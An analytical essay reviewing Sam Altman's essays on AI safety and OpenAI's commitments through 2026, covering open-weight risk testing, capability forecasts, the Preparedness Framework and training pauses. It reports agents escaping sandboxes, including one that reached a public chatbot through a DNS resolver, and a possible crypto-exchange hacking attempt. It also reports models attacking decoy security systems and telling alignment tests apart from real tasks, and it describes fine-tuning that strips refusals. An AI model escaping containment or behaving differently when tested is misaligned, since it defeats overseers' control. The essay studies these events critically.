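OpenAI had planned to release the weights in July, but Altman delayed the launch for more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo). The company released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), and the smaller one could run on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

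The main safety question was how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be harmful themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general abilities held up, so OpenAI's refusal training would barely slow such an attacker down.

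They then trained it further in two dangerous fields. The biology training used web browsing, expert data and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The cybersecurity training used puzzles from hacking competitions. The biology version beat o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, in cybersecurity, no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks, even with hints.

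OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what anyone could already download. On external biology tests, the attacker's version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They hadn't given the other models the same hostile training, so the real gap may have been smaller.

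Three outside reviewers, one of them the independent AI evaluator METR, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it didn't adopt was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best result. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little benefit from doing so on all of them.

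This was serious testing, and it resembles the reading on which Altman's two essays are compatible, where users get more control only after a threshold is met. But the tests covered only the attack methods of 2025, and later attackers may have better methods to use on the same weights. Comparing each release with existing open models also allows risk to build up in small steps. If ten releases in a row each added four points, the last would be 40 points above the starting level.

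OpenAI defended its release of open weights with Altman's argument about concentrated power. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the company wrote that it wanted AI to be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few", and hoped that undecided countries would build on democratic AI instead of autocratic AI. Altman also hoped for an open American AI stack "based on democratic values" (Fortune, 2025). But an authoritarian government could download the same weights and use them to read its citizens' messages.

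The release also transferred less power than this language suggests, because OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. Wheatley noted that they were still closed a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI found that its model Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was adding limits to at least its most capable models as it got closer to AGI.

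### Teenagers, adults and privacy

Six weeks after the open-weight release, Altman (2025) described a trade-off much more specifically in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that "some of our principles are in conflict" and that adults should get as much freedom as possible without harming others. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom.

An adult can ask ChatGPT to flirt or to help write a story that depicts a suicide, but a teenager cannot. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI says it will try to contact the parents, and will try the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent. These rules resemble the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Mill did not apply the principle to children.

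OpenAI can apply different rules to teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers. It planned to estimate age from the way people use ChatGPT, to treat users whose age is in doubt as minors, and in some cases or countries to ask for identification. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system misjudges 5% of each group. It would give 5 teenagers the adult version and 45 adults the teenage version. OpenAI could reduce the 5 by treating more users as minors when in doubt, but it would then restrict more adults or ask them for identification. Altman calls the loss of privacy "a worthy tradeoff".

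Readers can reasonably disagree with this decision, but Altman makes its terms clear by saying who gives up what and who benefits. He specifies none of this for the balance between safety and individual empowerment in *Three Observations*, where the people who gain freedom may not be the people who bear the risk.

### Trading in the other direction

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He gave this as an example of how the company's principles might change. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he had expected the trade-off to go the other way, with more freedom as the default direction and safety limits as the exceptions. *Our principles* also includes a commitment to err on the side of caution when OpenAI is uncertain and to keep "relaxing constraints with more evidence".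 This shifts the burden of proof, because a limit can now stay until there is evidence that users don't need it.

Altman complained in August about trading liberty for safety, although he had already accepted that OpenAI might have to restrict some liberty itself. He may therefore have been objecting to how much liberty others would give up.

By 30 November, Altman and Brockman no longer presented safety and individual empowerment as competing goals. OpenAI's statement describes human empowerment and control as the reason to keep building AI and also "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes". In a post the same day, quoted by Landymore, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow". Under this rule, empowering people would make it safer to build stronger AI, because the limit depends on the gap between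 human and AI capabilities. A developer that increased its models' capabilities faster than people's would have to slow down, even if its users wanted the next model.

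## Problems the essays treat as already solved

Limits like these make sense only if something important is still unsolved. Yet in each of the four essays, Altman writes at least once as if the hard part is over or soon will be. These statements are short, and some don't make clear whether he means only building very capable AI or also making it safe.

In September 2024 Altman wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Just before this, he concedes that many details remain to be worked out, but calls it a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge. The surrounding sentences are about learning from data and improving with scale, so "the remaining problems" most naturally means obstacles to better AI. Axios also read the line as a claim that scaling would keep improving AI. But Altman doesn't limit which problems he means, and in the next sentence he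 moves from AI getting better to people's lives getting better, which follows only if the AI is safe as well as capable. On this wider reading, safety is one of the details, and his warning about distractions applies to it too.

Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" is the least ambiguous, but it is only about building AGI. In the paragraph before it, he commits OpenAI to "continuing to advance our thinking on safety", which implies that the safety work is unfinished. He doesn't say that OpenAI knows how to make AGI safe, yet he goes straight on to announce that the company is turning to superintelligence.

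A month later he wrote, "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear." He then turns to public policy and public opinion, which he says matter a lot. The wide reading is better supported here, because Altman divides the work into a technical part and a social part. Alignment is at least partly a technical problem, so taken literally the sentence includes it. He probably meant only the road to more capable AI, since two paragraphs later he expects "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety". But then his division leaves out alignment, which is neither part of the clear road nor a matter of public opinion.

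*The Gentle Singularity* has two such statements. In the first, near the start, Altman says that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3. This is a claim about probabilities, and it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that in 2015 those insights had a 1% chance of arriving by now, that going from there to superintelligence has an 80% chance, and that aligning it has a 30% chance. The least likely part would be over, but the chance of an aligned superintelligence would still be only 24%.

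Near the end, Altman writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit" and that the dark parts are shrinking quickly. He has just described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company, so he presumably means the path to superintelligence. However, he used the word once before, for the "best path forward", which starts with solving alignment. If he means the same path both times, he is saying that researchers can already see most of the way to solving alignment.

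In *Ten years*, on OpenAI's website, Altman hints at how he may connect the two problems. He lists the company's 2017 work on human preferences, which he calls a rudimentary path to alignment, alongside a result in game playing and one in language. He says OpenAI knew it "needed to scale up each of these results with massive computational power". Someone who sees alignment as another early result to scale up could reasonably expect it to progress like everything else.

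### How the forecasts have turned out

Altman's confidence about capability has held up well. In January 2025 he predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. By June he was saying that agents that do "real cognitive work" had already arrived.

For software, he was right by the end of the year. Willison (2026) called November 2025 an inflection point, when slightly better models from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. It is less certain whether agents had materially changed companies' output by then. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark and that passed its automatic tests.

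Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He was correct, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a headline listed beside Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere must also match the sphere smoothly, without creases. An OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative.

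If anything, Altman was too cautious in *Three Observations* when he imagined a future software agent that "will not have the biggest new ideas". He was more accurate in saying that the agent would need a lot of supervision and be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others".

OpenAI's figures on AI research fit this description closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report on how unevenly such agents perform. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four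 hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model.

A 46% success rate is impressive for a single task, but in a project of ten such tasks, an agent that nobody corrected would complete all ten only about 0.04% of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and they probably pick ones they think an agent might manage. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. They set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

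In June 2025, Altman called AI-assisted research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and such research has grown since. It is too early to check his forecast that robots may start doing real-world tasks in 2027.

### Why this says little about alignment

Altman gives years for the arrival of agents, insights and robots, but none for solving the alignment problem. Someone who trusted his forecasts in 2025 would have done well, but that is little reason to trust him on alignment, because he never made a forecast about it that anyone could check.

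The successes are also weak evidence of alignment. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the goals of the system that wrote it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is aligned, and that an aligned and a misaligned model would each prove a certain theorem 90% of the time. If the model proves the theorem, the estimate should stay at 30%. A misaligned system has good reasons to do well on such tasks, since developers reward good work and are more likely to keep using a system that produces it.

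Developers can also make a model more capable without understanding what it has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large amount of data, a process he calls simpler and "less interpretable" than ordinary software development. Engineers can measure whether the predictions improve, but they need different methods to find out what goals the finished system has.

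An agent that completes a four-hour research task has at least kept working on what somebody asked it to do, which is some evidence of goal alignment in Pachocki's sense. OpenAI's September report also argues that an automated AI researcher could become an automated alignment researcher. This may be the most important benefit of the whole effort. But alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, so people would have to judge for themselves whether a proposed solution was right, possibly with advice from the kind of system they were trying to align.

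Alignment also becomes harder to test as models become more capable. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the environment looked fake or that the task was a trap. The same improvement that helps a model find a proof may therefore make its good behavior in tests weaker evidence that it is aligned.

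### One smooth curve

Altman's calm about the future depends both on solving problems and on his assumption that change will come gradually enough for people to keep up. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". To support this, he asks readers to compare how 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years actually felt.

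This is a good mathematical description of exponential growth. If something doubles every year, the coming year's gain is always twice the past year's. No point on the curve is special, so people who coped with the last doubling have some reason to think they will cope with the next.

Recursive self-improvement could break the pattern because it makes the growth rate depend on AI's current capability. Suppose each doubling in capability lets AI achieve the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Growth would be smooth up to that point, but it would not be gradual.

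Real progress would hit limits long before then. Experiments need chips, training runs take time, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its coding figures. Economists at METR have been studying whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Still, a few paragraphs before the smooth curve, Altman himself raises the possibility of a sharp acceleration, imagining "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be 10 or 120 times the old pace. At the faster rate, what used to be 20 years of research would happen during a two-month public consultation on AI.

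Steady technical progress can also have sudden practical effects. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row finishes the job 13% of the time if it is 98% reliable at each step, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. An employer might have no use for the 98% agent but rely on the 99.9% one. Willison saw something like this with coding agents in November 2025, when models that were only "incrementally better" crossed what he called an invisible capability line.

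Altman describes a less smooth history of AI development in *Reflections* than in the June essay. AI development "has taken many twists and turns", he wrote in January 2025, "and we expect more in the future".

### The acceleration of 2026

One such turn seems to have come in early 2026 and appears in OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token in a text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

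Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models to give developers a common measure of progress. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The differences look small for such a large change in what the models can do.

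In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated how fast the loss had been falling. They used 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll reports a range of about four to ten.

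The older rate of 0.022 a year wasn't smooth either. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 within months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three years at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining then hardly improved for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. After that, the loss fell steeply.

The data warrant caution. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models.

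The cause is also in dispute. AI help with research is one candidate, but gw thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. It then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. If so, the steep part is mostly catching up and should level off. METR's data can't yet rule this out.

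The best evidence for Altman's smooth curve is that broader measures of capability show no similar break in 2026. Techkoll reports this for two indexes that combine many tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced much of the recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which could raise their test scores without changing their loss. Users may therefore have experienced steadier progress in 2026 than the loss data suggest.

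But progress on the capability indexes had also sped up before Altman wrote the June essay. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist attributes this speedup to OpenAI alone. The slope of Anthropic's trend also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025.

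That second bend matters for recursive self-improvement. According to nostalgebraist, people have attributed it to coding agents that help with AI development. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't simply be the gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or so after it reached OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Outsiders still can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

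Iterative deployment relies on gradual change, with time between steps, so the size of the acceleration matters more than its cause. If society took a year to learn from each drop of 0.022 in the loss, it would now have to learn the same amount in 51 days. If the capability indexes are a better guide to what people have to adapt to, the time has only halved, from a year to six months, which is still very short for a legislature. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in their tests of public models that the change is also becoming more difficult to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

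OpenAI and Anthropic no longer write as if change will be gradual without intervention. In its September report, OpenAI said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that it must preserve human control if it does. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment means developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that no lab would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman had predicted a smooth curve in June 2025, but by November 2026 he wanted developers to agree on limits that would keep progress smooth. According to Mowshowitz, he said that common limits would "help ensure safety and control".

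### Risks that none of the essays names

Altman names some dangers in the four essays, including misaligned AI, lost jobs, inequality, wars over scarce computing power, surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of power. But five risks that are central to most discussions of advanced AI appear in none of the essays.

| Risk | Closest passage in the essays | What it would complicate |
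|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber misuse | Some things "will go really wrong" (June 2025) | Giving users a lot of freedom |
| Loss of control over AI | "Loss of autonomy" (February 2025) | Correcting problems after release |
| Deceptive AI systems | Social media feeds that exploit users' impulses (June 2025) | Learning from how released systems behave |
| Racing between developers | Former colleagues who became competitors (January 2025) | Solving alignment before distributing superintelligence |
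| Human extinction | "Extremely high-stakes challenges" (September 2024) | Making mistakes and adapting |

None of these passages is about the risk beside it. The "loss of autonomy" is what citizens suffer when a government watches them, not AI escaping human control. Altman mentions competitors while describing turnover at a growing company. The passage on feeds concerns manipulation of users rather than engineers. *The Intelligence Age* describes wars over access to AI that already exists, not developers cutting corners to build it first.

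Altman's definition of alignment implicitly covers deceptive and uncontrollable systems, but it doesn't help with misuse. An aligned model might refuse to help a terrorist, while a model that gives its users "a lot of freedom" might not. Altman doesn't mention terrorists and leaves society to decide the limits of that freedom.

The omissions don't show that Altman was unaware of these risks or thought them unimportant. He had written about extinction in 2015 and 2023, and OpenAI tested its open-weight models for biological and cyber dangers within two months of the last essay. On Conversations with Tyler in October 2025, he said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. Readers also can't infer a policy from what a short essay leaves out.

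The omissions show which of other people's objections Altman chose not to answer. Losey's commentary on *The Intelligence Age*, published eleven days after the essay, listed malicious use, warfare and the lack of international governance among the missing subjects. Altman wrote three more essays without discussing the first two as dangers of AI. His claim that people will "learn and adapt quickly" may be true of most mistakes, but not of one that causes extinction, and a reader of the essays alone wouldn't know that he had ever considered that risk.

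The June essay's most damaging omission is probably the race between developers. Altman's two steps work only if developers wait for the first before moving to the second, and he says that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building this technology. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead without solving alignment has a reason to do the same, even if its whole staff would prefer to wait.

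## Whether the safety conditions bind the company

Altman's order of steps helps in a race only if a company would keep to it while a rival pulled ahead. That depends on whether safety is a condition the company must meet or a need it has merely stated. A binding condition has four parts: a trigger that brings it into force, a standard the company has to meet, a judge who decides whether the company has met it, and a consequence if it hasn't.

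A landlord who says her new building needs to be safe has only stated a need. She is bound if nobody may move in until an inspector certifies that the wiring and exits comply with the fire code. That rule has a trigger (moving in), a standard (the fire code), a judge (the inspector) and a consequence (the building stays empty). If she inspected the building herself, she would be deciding whether the wiring was good enough while losing rent every month.

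AI developers have the same conflict of interest. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the world $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $10 billion. If the release has no other benefits, it makes sense for the world only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, but for the developer at any chance up to 10%. If the true chance is 5%, a developer deciding for itself could assess the evidence honestly and still release the model.

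Self-imposed conditions aren't worthless, since employees may refuse to break them and customers may punish a company that does. They are just weaker.

### The essays

| Essay | Trigger | Standard | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | None | None | None | None |
| *Reflections* | None | Leading the world in safety research | None | None |
| *Three Observations* | AGI getting closer | None | OpenAI, by implication | Unspecified limits |
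| *The Gentle Singularity* | Wide distribution of superintelligence | A robust guarantee of alignment | None | None |

The standard in *Reflections* is about safety research, not any particular system, so a company could lead the world in that research and still release a dangerous model if the whole field was behind.

The June 2025 essay comes closest to binding the company. Altman wants developers to solve alignment and "then" focus on distribution, which makes alignment a condition for wide distribution, and he sets a demanding standard for alignment. But he doesn't say who should decide whether developers have met that standard, or what should happen if they haven't. A developer could therefore start distributing superintelligence as soon as it believed it had solved alignment.

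Nobody expects a blog post to appoint an inspector, so OpenAI's formal commitments are a fairer test.

### OpenAI's formal commitments

OpenAI's most drastic promise is in its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. The Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide how close a rival was and whether it was safety-conscious enough.

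The promise to stop competing may already have lapsed. When OpenAI launched its model Astra in September 2026, Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fortune recalled in its interview with Altman. If he was right, no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI. The five principles that Altman set out in April 2026 do not include the promise.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, listed three features of OpenAI's structure that were meant to keep its incentives right: the Charter clause, a cap on investors' returns, and overall control by a nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit still appoints that corporation's board.

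In the same 2023 document, OpenAI promised to change its release plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It named three dangers that might shift the balance: helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. It didn't say how to measure that balance. It also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase, but gave no way to measure either kind of progress.

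In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to a new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into the four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

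Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, it would have meant less than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power the company had in mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and tripled its supply every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units, and the team's 20 units a year would add up to 80, or 2% of the total. The pledge had a precise standard, but only OpenAI could see the figures, and it faced no set penalty for abandoning the team.

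### The Preparedness Framework

Of OpenAI's commitments, the Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023, comes closest to a binding condition. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal group advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

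OpenAI applied the framework to Astra and announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, declared its safeguards sufficient, and launched the model within days.

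The trigger worked well, because OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. The standard is harder to assess. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

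These are large improvements, but the model still complied with about one in 12 forbidden requests, which left the other safeguards to catch them. OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. It also chose and graded the tests itself, and gave itself a pass 25 days after its warning.

The framework also has an escape clause, added in April 2025, that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even under those conditions, one reckless developer could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards.

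An agreement with Delaware's attorney general, made as part of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, strengthens the framework. Under it, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano later joined, can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. This gives the committee real authority to judge releases, though it sits inside OpenAI. The power the agreement spells out concerns releases, whereas the July 2026 escape happened during testing.

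Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, takes in that much in roughly 40 minutes. The developer writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

| Commitment | Trigger | Standard | Judge | Consequence |
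|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | None for OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | Dangers of release start to outweigh benefits | None | OpenAI | Significant change to release plans |
| Superalignment team (2023) | None | 20% of mid-2023 computing power, four years | OpenAI | None |
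| Preparedness Framework (2023, revised 2025) | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by the board committee | Delay release or development |
| *Our principles* (2026) | Unspecified periods | Serious problems "sufficiently solved" | Not named | Not "proceeding further" |

The last row is weaker than its wording suggests. Altman writes that OpenAI expects such periods, which is a forecast rather than a commitment, and he mentions governments as collaborators without giving them any power to refuse. He also promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. This would make a broken commitment easier to notice, but it also implies that OpenAI can rewrite the principles.

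### The safety case

Altman took a firmer position in September 2026, when he told Fortune that OpenAI needs a credible safety case for its models. Unlike the condition in the June 2025 essay, this one applies before training as well as before distribution, so it would also cover models that OpenAI never distributes.

Altman's safety conditions still lack an outside check like the one Britain requires for offshore oil platforms. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required operators to write a safety case for each installation, identifying what could cause a major accident and showing that they have controlled the risks. The operator can't run the installation until a regulator accepts the safety case.

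Altman's version includes the document and the consequence, but he names nobody outside OpenAI who has to find the case credible. Publishing each case would partly make up for this, since outsiders could at least look for weak points. An AI regulator would also lack the decades of accidents that an oil regulator can learn from, and would have to judge arguments about systems that nobody has built before.

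### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also stopped work twice when none of its written commitments clearly required it to. After its agents escaped in July, it immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, citing the escape and the early warnings about Astra.

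OpenAI resumed work in stages, restoring a limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewing each type of work separately, with safety and alignment research among the first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

During the pause, OpenAI built a monitoring system that meets all four tests on a small scale. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20%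 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The second pause came soon afterwards. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access escaped during an information-search test. The agent could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and a staff member said that all inference for them had stopped as well. This time, instead of setting a length for the pause, the company would resume work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others.

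These pauses are the best evidence that safety can override OpenAI's commercial interests. No regulator had ordered them, and they delayed important research in a very competitive industry. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was more skeptical and pointed out that OpenAI was also short of computing power. Heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power loses somewhat less by pausing training, because it may be able to use the idle chips for customers. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI held individual runs back until they met new security rules.

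The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI will stop in time, because both followed an escape. The second escape came 23 days after OpenAI had judged its new controls good enough to restart its largest run, and the company admitted that the escape "exposed a gap in our controls". Kahn adds that an outside research firm, Transluce AI, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI hadn't answered Fortune's questions about this. Even an honest company can misjudge its own safeguards, which is another reason to have someone outside the company assess them.

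### The mission statement and the dismissals

OpenAI's nonprofit dropped references to safety and financial return from the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024. Its filings for 2022 and 2023 had described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

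The shorter wording shows little by itself. OpenAI had used it in its 2018 Charter and at the start of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which also discusses existential risk at length. OpenAI used it again in August 2026 when explaining why it had paused training.

The mission still has some legal force. Under the agreement with Delaware, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety questions. When the mission included the word "safely", a director could have said that an unsafe product failed it by definition. Now the director has to argue that the product wouldn't benefit humanity. That is usually easy to argue if the product would cause a disaster, but harder if it is useful and has only a small chance of causing one.

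OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is more serious. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

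The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good safety reasons for talking to an evaluator and still share something that the rules protect. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, and the public evidence doesn't show what the three disclosed. But the firings matter for the four tests whichever account is closer to the truth, because an outside judge depends on what insiders tell it, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute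 may tell it less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what its staff may share with evaluators and showing evaluators those rules.

### The proposal for limits

The proposal that Altman and Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026 has two principles. There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

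That choice is better than it may look. Monitoring is becoming less reliable, as Pachocki has warned, so a threshold based on it could stop a company that is otherwise doing well.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", and other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 gives about 2.1. At a perplexity of 2.1, predicting the next token is on average as uncertain as choosing between 2.1 equally likely options.

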